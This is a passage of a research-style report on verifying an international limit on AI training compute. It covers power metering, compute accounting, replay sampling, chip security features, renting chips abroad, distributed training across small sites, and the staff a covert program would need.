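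The detector's weak point is its reference recordings, which inspectors have to make on the operator's chips. When Kimpson added a small amount of training to the recordings, the detector missed hidden training with no sign that it had failed. When the recordings left out a type of permitted work, the detector raised constant alarms, so inspectors would notice the mistake.

Putting a probe on every chip would take millions of devices. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead simulated a single meter on a whole site's supply. Taking two readings a second, the meter detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways to hide the rhythm of the training steps, only making the steps extremely uneven worked well. The version that hid runs best left about one in eight undetected after a day.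 But uneven steps make training less efficient, and in a small test with real training, this version needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

That penalty would stretch a 33-day run on 10,000 H100e to about 64 days. The delay would inconvenience a government but hardly deter it. Scher and Thiergart think verification should aim to make a prohibited run take more than a hundred times as long, although they consider weaker measures useful in combination.

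The rhythm that the meter detects is also not unique to training, since large batches of automated questions can produce a similar one. A battery between the chips and the meter can smooth out the rhythm. Operators may install such batteries anyway to protect the grid, in which case inspectors would need a meter on the chips' side of the battery. Most importantly, the simulation has not been tested against measurements from a real multi-chip site.

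If the agreement allows training runs below the ceiling, inspectors would have to not only detect training but also find out how large each run is and whether it matches the declaration.

### Adding up the operations

Compute accounting compares the work a site declares with the work its chips could have done. Power use is an imperfect measure of the work done because the energy per operation depends on the arithmetic format, the chip's voltage and how far data travels inside the machine, all of which the operator controls.

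Suppose a state declares 100 units of work, and honest work could take anywhere from 1.0 to 1.3 joules per unit. If it does the declared work at 1.0, it can use another 30 joules before the total looks suspicious. If hidden work takes 0.6 joules per unit, 50 extra units fit into the gap. The general limit is:

hidden work = (highest − lowest energy per declared unit) × declared units ÷ lowest energy per hidden unit

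Uncertainty about cooling and idle power adds to this. Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so operators have less room to cheat at a site that really is busy.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the quantities in this calculation on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work in 8-bit arithmetic runs faster. The 116% is an upper limit, but they also found a schedule that would hide at least 41% without using more energy than honest work. If inspectors could re-run the declared work and place further restrictions on the operator, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

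Hiding just 5.9% of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100e would allow 10^25 operations in about 20 days. The same share of a national stock of a million H100e would allow 10^27 in about 200 days if the state could combine the hidden work into one run. Because this share allows more training as stocks grow and algorithms improve, Baker and colleagues consider checks from outside the chip most suitable for the early years of an agreement.

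### Re-running a sample of the work

To check a declared training run, inspectors can have the operator save copies of the weights at intervals and log which data the chips processed in between. They pick a segment at random, load the weights saved at its start, repeat the training on other machines and compare the result with the next saved copy. They can check a sample of a model's answers the same way.

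Take the state with a million declared H100e that uses 10,000 of them for a secret run and reports their work as serving. If a segment always covers the same amount of chip time, 1% of that month's segments are false. The earlier formula for sampling chips applies here too. If inspectors check 300 random segments, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Inspectors would need about 100 checks on average to find the first false segment. At nine checks a day, that takes 11 days, a third of the length of the run. If they spread the 300 checks over a year instead, only about 0.09% of the segments would be false, and the chance of finding one would fall to 24%. Inspectors therefore need to sample continuously, but the sample can stay small however many chips the state has, as long as the share of false segments is the same.

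This works only if inspectors can recognize a false segment. If nine out of ten false segments pass, 300 checks have a 26% chance of exposing the run, and if all of them pass, no number of checks will help. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might fabricate results instead of computing them, and that testing for such forgeries is still an open research problem. Serving is hard to check because small numerical differences between machines can change an answer, and accepting near matches makes forgery easier.

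An operator can also declare only real work but exaggerate how many chips it needed. Every segment would still replay correctly, and the spare chips could be used for secret training. Inspectors would therefore have to check how long the work should take and how much power it should use, as well as whether the result is right. This accounting also depends on re-running the work. Kimpson and colleagues assume in their power calculation that the declared work really ran, which only re-running or a similar check can show.

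Like chip counts, sampling can't detect anything outside the pool inspectors draw from. It misses undeclared sites, as well as chips the operator lists as idle or broken, unless inspectors confirm those chips are switched off.

This method requires a computer that both sides trust, because the inspected state won't hand its weights to a rival, and the rival won't trust a test that runs on the state's own machines. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster where the inspecting side supplies and runs the machines, while the inspected side controls the building and everything that leaves it. Inspectors might then learn little more than whether a segment passed.

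### Network monitoring and security features on the chips

Inspectors can also monitor or limit the links between machines. If 30 chips are enough to serve a model, inspectors can allow fast links within each group of 30 and only slow links between groups. This leaves serving mostly unaffected but makes it much harder to train on thousands of chips together. The limit becomes less effective if developers learn to train over slow links, and it is impractical at a site that also does large legal training runs.

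*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped fingerprint of all traffic between a data center and the outside world. Nobody can reconstruct the content from the fingerprints, and the operator later has to show that its declared work matches them. This would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network. But the weights of a large model fit on a single disk, so inspectors would also have to search people leaving the building. Baker and colleagues would also sample the traffic between servers, or even between chips. That requires the operator to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key, and tapping all of it would require new hardware around the chips.

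The chips themselves could provide the most detailed evidence of what they are doing. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could log each job and sign the record with a secret key. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have sold or announced chips with related features. However, a graduate student with a laptop broke the security module in Intel's processors in 2020, and Intel counted 55 flaws found in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. A state with physical possession of the chips could attempt much more. Baker and colleagues say that insecure chips may need replacing, and estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

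Neither Washington nor Beijing would easily trust the other's chips. China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). The same article describes two startups working on parts of the problem. Lucid Computing's software runs in a protected area of the chip and reports whether the chip is training, while Amodo Design re-runs samples of the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that separate security processors attached to the chips could soon build on commercial technology, but need more research before they can resist a determined government.

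Researchers disagree about how close these checks are to working. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data center computation, but could after five years of serious effort. They assumed that militaries would use the same technology and that models could be trained across many small sites. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the technical checks until research advances. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, partly because the inspectors they propose can have suspicious chips switched off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it computes, so an agreement that shuts down most large clusters would be easier to verify than one that lets them run below a ceiling.

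### What inspectors learn along the way

Koopmanschap and Barten assess whether checks are technically feasible but leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Those problems are especially serious at declared sites, because a single cluster can serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an inspector checking a training run might see how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and how the developer organizes its work. A rival could use this information to estimate how quickly the state could mobilize its computing in a crisis.

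The sensors have the same problem. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. A slow meter on the whole building probably reveals much less than a fast probe on each chip, but it gives weaker evidence.

Daley argues that this conflict is self-reinforcing. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement cite this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, since it also lets the inspecting side extract more secrets from data it has already stored. Daley proposes that the inspected state verify exactly what inspectors collect, keep and pass on, but admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a national government.

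His main precedent is the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

An AI agreement could avoid the same dispute by exempting military data centers. An exemption with no size limit would probably defeat the agreement, because a military site with 100,000 H100e could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in 11 months without an inspector ever entering. Capping the exemption might solve this if the training ceiling is high, but not if it is low. If each state could keep 1,000 exempt H100e, those chips would need 91 years for a 10^27 FLOP run but only 33 days for a 10^24 FLOP run.

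The cap would have to cover all military sites together, and inspectors would have to count the chips inside, which would reveal some information to rivals. Generals may find these measures easier to accept than a replay of their work. States could also move military computing out of shared clusters, so that inspectors could examine the commercial ones without learning military secrets. Harack and colleagues assume instead that an agreement may have to cover even very sensitive uses, and design their checks to work under secrecy.

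### Renting chips abroad

A state can rent chips in another country, through a company with no apparent connection to it, instead of using its own data centers. At an assumed $3 per H100e per hour, 10,000 of them for 33 days would cost about $24 million, compared with roughly $310 million to buy the same number of H100s. The state's own chip accounts would show no gap, and its electricity use would not rise.

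The order would look unusual to the cloud provider, however, because few companies rent 10,000 linked chips for a month. If the state split the order among several front companies, it could lose the fast links between the chips. It would also have to put its secret model on machines in a foreign country, where the provider or the local intelligence service might copy it.

Whether anyone finds the run depends mostly on the host country. If the host has joined the agreement, inspectors can sample the rented chips like any others, even if the renter used a false name. If it has not, the renter may face only the provider's own checks. Governments could require providers to verify who their customers really are, as banks must, and to report large training jobs. Daley says a real agreement would need cooperation from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

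Even if inspectors found the run, they would still have to establish who was behind it. The provider might be an accomplice or a victim, and the customer might be a private company breaking the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, since they should notice these before international inspectors do. A report would then point to the customer, and a provider that failed to report a violation would look complicit. But inspectors are unlikely to find evidence in a data center that links a front company to the government that paid for it.

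## Splitting the training across many small sites

A hall with 10,000 H100e needs about 10 MW and heavy cooling equipment. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, draw about 16 kW, and could run in the back room of an office. A state could therefore try to evade a search for large data centers by training one model on chips at many separate addresses. The loss in training speed and model quality depends mostly on how often the sites have to exchange data.

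### Why training normally needs fast links

In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own batch of text. After every step, the groups average the corrections they calculated for each weight, so the copies stay identical. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate that for a model of 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek's R1, each group has to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes per step, which takes roughly ten seconds. When the same chips only answer users' questions, they exchange about a hundred-thousandth as much data with other groups.

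Sending 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes 320 seconds at 25 Gbit/s, the speed at which the 16-chip rule treats machines as one cluster. At 1 Gbit/s it takes 2.2 hours. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model of about this size over home connections with 60 Mbit/s uploads would take 5,000 years.

### Training with few exchanges

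Low-communication methods let each site train alone for a while. Most of them build on DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own data for many steps, sometimes hundreds, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved since the start of the round. This difference is its update.
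4. Each site compresses its update by keeping only the largest changes and rounding them. It stores what it left out and adds it to its next update.
5. The sites exchange their updates, average them and apply the average to the weights they started with. The result is the starting point for the next round.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) shrank their updates 146-fold. Each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, instead of sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each. The table applies the same compression to a 1-terabyte update.

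| Link | Uncompressed | Compressed 146-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | 320 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 55 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 9 minutes |

If the sites exchange updates after every 100 steps of ten seconds each, they have about 17 minutes between exchanges, longer than any time in the right-hand column. But the table covers only one update sent in one direction. If ten sites each download the other nine updates directly, the exchange takes about eight minutes at 1 Gbit/s but 82 minutes at 100 Mbit/s, which is too long.

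The sites also learn less from the same amount of computation. While they train alone their weights drift apart, and the average of several different models can be worse than any one of them. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, the extra computation needed for the same result is:

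extra computation = (number of sites)^0.195

This extrapolation gives a factor of about 6 for 10,000 sites. Epoch AI calls it naive, and nobody has tested it near that scale.

If a site doesn't have enough memory to hold all of a model, several sites can each hold some of the model's layers and pass intermediate results to one another. They then have to communicate at every training step, which makes slow links a much bigger problem.

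### What developers have demonstrated

The table lists some of the largest published runs over ordinary long-distance connections.

| Model | Weights | Sites | Links | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | Internet | Chips idle 18% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20, with 8 B200s each | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up | Chips idle 5.5% of the time |
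| Google's test model (2026) | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2 to 5 Gbit/s | No loss of quality |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 single A100s in 5 US data centers | About 1,300 Mbit/s down, 860 up | About 35% slower than in one place |

Covenant-72B is the most relevant to a secret program, because its developers trained it to completion on 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in a data center on nearly twice as much text. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half the lowest proposed ceiling. Each site's eight B200s are worth about 20 H100e, so the 16-chip rule would have covered every site.

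The reported 5.5% idle time seems too low for the stated connection speeds. Each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at 500 Mbit/s would take ten minutes, but Lidin and colleagues report exchanges of 70 seconds. With ten-minute exchanges, the chips would have been working only about two-thirds of the time. The sites probably had faster connections than stated.

Orion-100B is larger than Covenant-72B but is weaker evidence, because its developers trained it for only two days on about a thousandth as much text. They ran three copies of the model, each split across 16 chips. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz presents this as a test of the system and says the team stopped because of cost. The 35% also covers only the training phases, and pauses to synchronize the copies took up another 18% of the time.

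Google has the most resources of these developers, and it wants the technique for its own data centers. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that models trained this way matched conventionally trained ones on benchmarks. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the method, in which a central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready without waiting for the others. In simulations with 150,000 chips that each fail about once a year, a single tightly linked cluster did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 98% for eight loosely linked ones. Splitting a run over a few large sites can therefore offset some of the efficiency lost to drift between copies of the model.

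At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation that went into Grok 4, a frontier model. Epoch AI found that the computation used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, but doubted that their developers could collect enough chips to catch up this decade. It also judged that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably technically feasible. That judgment matters more here than the forecast, because a government with a hidden stock would already have the chips.

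### MIRI's test of its own rule

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty with the 16-chip rule, also studied how to evade the rule. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarized the results in April, and the full report followed on 28 May. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates an evader whose sites each stay below 16 H100e, have 100 Mbit/s connections, and train for up to 740 days. Rahman bases the 740-day limit on how long a run can last before better algorithms overtake it, assuming a treaty slows algorithmic progress to 50% a year.

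The simulator multiplies the computation the chips perform by an efficiency:

efficiency = loss from drifting × loss from compression × loss from averaging many copies

Drift between exchanges reduces the value by 2% to 10%, and compression reduces it by about 1%. Averaging causes the largest loss, leaving 15% to 90% of the value. If sites share a copy of the model, a fourth factor accounts for the loss from compressing the intermediate results.

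Rahman also adjusts for memory. For any amount of training computation there is a best model size, and a small site may not have enough memory for a model that big. The evader then trains a smaller model for too long, with diminishing returns. The fourth column below gives the size of the run in a single data center that would have produced an equally good model.

| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Efficiency | Equivalent run in one data center | Hardware cost |
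|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2, with 16 H100s each | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34, with 16 GH200s each | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625, with 50 A100s each | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706, with 16 H100s each | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The first row shows that four ordinary servers in two rooms could pass the strictest ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, in two years, and no one would pick them out from satellite images or electricity readings. Rahman concludes that distributed training can break every threshold in existing or proposed rules. The lower rows support this for thresholds that count only FLOP.

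They don't support the claim for the model's ability. From the second row to the last, the number of sites grows 138-fold and the cost grows more than 100-fold, but the model improves only as much as it would from about three times the computation. If the run takes the full 740 days, the chips in the last row would average under 3% of their peak speed, presumably because they would spend most of that time waiting for data. The same 75,000 H100s in one data center could train an equally good model in nine days.

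The loophole Rahman found is that the 16-chip rule measures a cluster by its speed alone, but some slower chips have a lot of memory. Fifty A100s, Nvidia's previous generation, count as 15.8 H100e and have 4,000 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while sixteen H100s have 1,280. A site full of A100s can therefore stay under the limit and hold a much larger model. The drafters had already banned any unregistered group of chips that works on a job together, wherever the chips are. But inspectors who found one small site would struggle to prove that it was part of such a group.

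MIRI's revised rule also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. This cuts the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion, and the evader needs about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. In April, MIRI wrote that the change nearly doubles the evader's costs, but the full report estimates an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which is the better figure.

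The GH200 and A100 sites would exceed the new limit, but the sites in the first and last rows of the table have exactly 1,280 gigabytes and would still be legal on their own. The cheapest way to break the lowest ceiling therefore costs as much as before.

The limit may do more against a state that starts from a finished model. Sites with little bandwidth can help with reinforcement learning by generating answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model while a central site does the training. The company Prime Intellect collected answers from more than 800 machines this way in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But each site needs enough memory for its copy. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 1,600 gigabytes, fits on 50 A100s but not on 16 H100s, unless the operator rounds the weights further, which can make the answers worse.

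### How far to trust the simulator

MIRI wants governments to adopt the agreement whose weak point it tested, so it has an interest in finding the problem fixable, though it did publish figures that make its own rule look weak. Its conclusion that a secret network would very probably be discovered has less support, because the simulator models training, not detection. The April summary argues that an evader would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites. But in the simulator's results, 34 sites are enough to reach 10^25 FLOP, or perhaps 170 under the new memory limit, and the largest network in the table has 4,706.

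The simulated losses are also extrapolations. Rahman fitted them to experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion weights, then extended them to as many as 250 times more copies. He treats the conclusion that the thresholds are crossed as robust, but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP as very uncertain. He cites the 94.5% working time of one comparison run, Covenant-72B, as confirmation, despite the problem with its download times.

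Epoch AI's estimate is the closest thing to a second opinion, though it isn't fully independent, because one of the treaty's drafters commented on the article and Rahman built on earlier work by Epoch AI's researchers. Epoch AI's estimate is more favorable to the evader, with a sixfold loss at 10,000 sites, while Rahman estimates a 6.6-fold loss at only 625. But it doesn't account for sites too small to hold the right model. Cruz, whose company competes with the Covenant developers, writes that adding full copies of a model brings diminishing returns after the first couple of dozen, which fits the flattening in MIRI's results.

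Rahman assumes his evader has 100 Mbit/s connections, which suit a private group in rented rooms. A government could probably get faster ones, since it can lay fiber or tell a telephone company to provide it. With 1 Gbit/s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 16 sites in the simulator instead of 34, and the hardware costs $13 million instead of $31 million. With 10 Mbit/s it takes 3,082 sites and $2.8 billion, so slow links would be a strong obstacle if anyone could impose them. Rahman considers a cap on internet speeds politically impossible, and a cheating state would be unlikely to enforce one on itself.

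### Ten sites or thousands

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies linking a few big data centers from communities training over the internet. A state could copy either approach or choose something in between. The table compares three ways of housing 100,000 H100e. It uses Epoch AI's rate of loss, 35% utilization, and Rahman's figure of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, which comes from Meta's Llama 3 run.

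| | 10 sites of 10,000 | 100 sites of 1,000 | 6,250 sites of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation needed | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 5.5 times |
| Time for the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP | 52 days | 82 days | 6 months at the very least |
| Power per site | 10 MW | 1 MW | 16 kW |
| Eight-chip servers per site | 1,250 | 125 | 2 |
| Hardware failures per site | 5 a day | One every 2 days | One every 4 months |

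The same run takes 33 days in a single data center. The six-month estimate for the smallest sites assumes that each could hold a model of the right size, but none could. Rahman's results suggest that 6,250 such sites would not match a 10^26 FLOP run in any reasonable time. To make up for the loss with more hardware, a state would have to hide several times as many chips, and the gap in its chip accounts would grow accordingly.

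Splitting the training across ten sites loses little, and the links are easy to provide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, with a hundred times the power this program would use. China already has a suitable network, the national research network CENI. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that CENI moved 72 terabytes from a telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, or 100 Gbit/s. At that rate, a 1-terabyte update would take 80 seconds to send without compression. Tom's Hardware reports that the network spans more than 40 cities and 55,000 kilometers of fiber.

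Claims about how well China trains models over such distances are harder to check. Aliyeva (2025) writes in *China unveils largest AI supercomputer* that the linked data centers reach about 98% efficiency. Gizmodo (2025) traces the news of the launch to the state-run Science and Technology Daily. Moving a telescope's data quickly is not evidence of efficient training, so the 98% remains unverified. China Telecom has announced a more relevant test, though this too is a company's account of its own product. According to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Successfully Completes the Pilot Commercial Deployment of Large Language Model*, it trained a model of 177 billion weights on 1,024 GPUs over a 500-kilometer fiber loop between Tianjin and Beijing.

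No one has published headcounts for any of these designs. Rahman expects a scattered network to need a much larger workforce than one data center, but the failure rate suggests that repairs alone wouldn't require one. About 48 of 100,000 chips would fail each day. If a pair of technicians can visit two of the smallest sites a day, 24 pairs could keep up. If each pair installed one cluster a day, 25 pairs could install all 6,250 in a year. Many faults need only a restart, and a training method that doesn't wait for missing sites would let the operator leave a broken cluster unrepaired for weeks.

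But the 6,250 clusters need rooms, wiring, and internet contracts at 6,250 addresses. Landlords, electricians and neighbors will see some of this, even if they don't know what the machines do. Ten large sites need construction crews and guards, whom a government can select and watch more easily. Both designs use the same 12,500 servers, which trucks can deliver to the ten large sites over a few weeks, while the small sites require someone to break up the shipments and send two servers to each address.

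More sites also mean more chances for a rival to find one. If each of ten sites has a 5% chance of discovery in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance that a rival finds at least one is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

A program with 100 sites has the same overall risk of discovery only if each site's chance of being discovered is about one in 200. With 6,250 sites, that chance has to be below one in 12,000. A back room might well be that unlikely to be spotted by satellite, but it is probably more likely than that to be exposed by a break-in, a fire, a curious landlord or an employee who quits.

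Sites of 1,000 H100e look like the best compromise for a state that wants to pass a ceiling of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Their cooling equipment resembles a supermarket's, so they are about as hard to spot from above as far smaller sites, and each has enough memory for any current model. The 16-chip rule already bans unregistered sites of this size, so the difficulty is finding them.

### Inspecting a small site

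Network traffic might reveal training at a declared data center, where inspectors can measure it, but it is unlikely to lead them to an undeclared site. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a small model on two machines that synchronized only every 500 steps. This cut the traffic between them from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still easy to distinguish from the small amount of data that answering questions produces. Inspectors would have no such measurements from an undeclared site. Rahman estimates that such a site could take part in a run of more than 10^25 FLOP with under 40 Mbit/s of encrypted traffic, less than the average American home connection can upload, and could disguise the pattern with pauses and filler data.

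Inspectors would therefore depend on tips, purchase records or missing chips to choose which buildings to visit. Rahman cites as a precedent the nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia made on each other's territory, up to 18 a year. At that rate, visiting 6,250 known addresses would take almost 350 years. Inspections help against a scattered network only if finding one site leads inspectors to the others.

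Whether finding one site exposes the others depends on how the operator has connected them. A seized server may hold the model's weights, the training software and the address from which it fetched the last update. In the Covenant run, the sites never contacted each other directly. They exchanged updates through online storage, so a single site would have led inspectors to the storage service, whose records could then have exposed the rest. A government could run that storage itself and route the connections through intermediaries, and a foreign inspector would have no right to the storage records unless the agreement granted one.

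Small sites are also easier to hide from an announced inspection. An operator can't empty a hall of 10,000 H100e before the inspectors arrive, but it can move two servers out in a van within an hour, or erase them remotely and describe them as a university's spare equipment. If the servers hold sixteen H100s and nothing ties them to other machines, keeping them there may even be legal. Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites simultaneously, since the network can keep training after losing a few and the operator would use any warning to clean up the others. That requires the inspectors to know most of the sites already.

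Rahman rates challenge inspections, the memory limit and a chip registry with location checks as moderately effective against a state, and whistleblower programs and traffic monitoring as weak or worse. He rates none of the measures as highly effective against a state, although he gives several that rating against private groups. He argues that the measures work in combination, mainly because every rule that forces the evader to use more sites also leaves more for the other methods to detect. A state that settles for 10^24 FLOP needs only two rooms, which leaves almost nothing for the combined measures to detect.

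## Staff, money and intelligence collection

Even a program that fits in two rooms needs people who know how to train a model. Those people can defect, confide in a friend or give an inspector an unconvincing answer, and their absence from public life may alert foreign analysts. How much this helps a rival detect the program depends on how many people it needs and how many of them know enough to expose it.

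### How many people it takes

The best public evidence on team size is the contributor lists in developers' papers about their models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4 (85 of them core), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 (222 core) and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini (712 core). The companies define a contributor differently, and all three models date from 2023 or 2024. The lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers, but they include people a secret program could do without, such as those who prepared GPT-4 for public release.

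GPT-4 is a useful comparison for a 10^25 FLOP run because its training run was only about twice that size. The table uses GPT-4's contributor list for the smaller program and the lists for Llama 3 and Gemini for the larger one, although neither of those runs came close to 10^27 FLOP. The other figures are rough assumptions.

| Staff | 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100e | 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
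| Researchers and training engineers | 85 to 290 | 220 to 1,250 |
| Repair, cooling and power technicians | 30 | 150 |
| Guards | 50 | 100 |
| Buyers, managers, security officers | 20 | 50 |
| Total while the program runs | about 185 to 390 | about 520 to 1,550 |
| Builders, beforehand | 250 worker-years | 2,500 worker-years |

Staffing one job around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take leave. Six technicians on duty at a time could probably replace the five or so chips that fail each day at the smaller site and look after the cooling and power equipment. The estimate for builders assumes that a data center costs $10 million per megawatt, excluding chips, and that a quarter of this pays for labor at $100,000 per worker-year. A state that reuses an existing building needs far fewer builders. A state that diverts chips from its own factories also needs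 accomplices there.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands. The number depends on whom one counts, since frontier companies have thousands of technical staff, while all software engineers and AI chip company employees number in the tens of millions. If 10,000 people worldwide have the needed skills, the smaller program needs 1% to 3% of them. If only 1,000 do, it needs 9% to 29%, and a single state would have to train many of its own experts.

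Improving algorithms takes fewer people and chips than training a large model. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less than 8 H100 equivalents. A few researchers with one server could therefore do useful work, and Scher knows of no reliable way to detect such a group. Testing other methods takes large experiments, for which the researchers would need time on the hidden cluster.

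Most of the staff don't need to know what the program is for. The state can tell builders that they are working on an ordinary data center and give guards almost any cover story. But a technician who replaces AI chips knows what they are. Under the 16-chip rule, a technician who also learns that the site is undeclared knows enough to report a breach, whereas under a limit on FLOP alone, only the researchers who know the size of the training run know enough.

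### What recruitment leaves behind

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his 1940 discovery, made with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. He found no response in the journals, and he noticed that American physicists known for their work on fission had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the United States had made the research secret because it was trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. American physicists had in fact been holding back fission papers since 1940, at first voluntarily. Before Flyorov wrote, Soviet spies had also reported to Moscow on bomb research in Britain.

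Flyorov could draw this conclusion because scientists had published openly on fission and then stopped abruptly. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods private, so an absence of papers is weaker evidence. If an agreement also restricted research, scientists everywhere would stop publishing on the restricted subjects, whether or not their governments were cheating.

Analysts would learn more by following individuals. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the intelligence staff of a hypothetical American government project keep lists of the most important Chinese AI organizations and researchers. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the relevant experts to confirm that they have not joined a covert project. An analyst could record when a researcher stops publishing or traveling to conferences, or leaves an employer without naming a new one.

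Many of these changes have innocent causes. If an agency follows 10,000 researchers and 5% drop out of view each year because they retire, join a startup or change fields, it has 500 ordinary cases to explain. Another 200 who left one at a time for a secret program would be hard to pick out. If 40 specialists in running thousands of chips together left three companies within a few months, that would be more suspicious. The method would probably work worst just after an agreement takes effect, because a halt would force thousands of researchers to change jobs at once, and a secret program could hire some of them without attracting attention.

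A careful state can also avoid most of these signs. It can recruit graduates whose names are on no foreign list, keep publishing old work by the people it has recruited, or restrict travel for all its AI researchers. The best cover is probably to have scientists keep their ordinary jobs and work for the program on the side. Scher suggests that inspectors could use the methods companies use to catch employees with a second job, such as checking door-badge records and network activity. This would require the state to let foreign inspectors monitor its researchers at work.

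### AI systems in place of researchers

If AI systems can do more of the research, a state has to recruit fewer people. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision as of August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

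Both companies measured their own systems, and Anthropic's models made the ratings behind the 26%. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. More than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In a less favorable outside test, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished conference papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

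The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how many researchers a program could do without, because writing code is only part of their work. If AI let the smaller program manage with a quarter of its researchers, it would need 21 to 73 instead of 85 to 290, and its total staff would fall from 185–390 to about 120–175. Most of the remaining staff would be technicians, guards, buyers and managers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also expects people to remain as leaders, to build and maintain data centers, and to oversee the AI systems.

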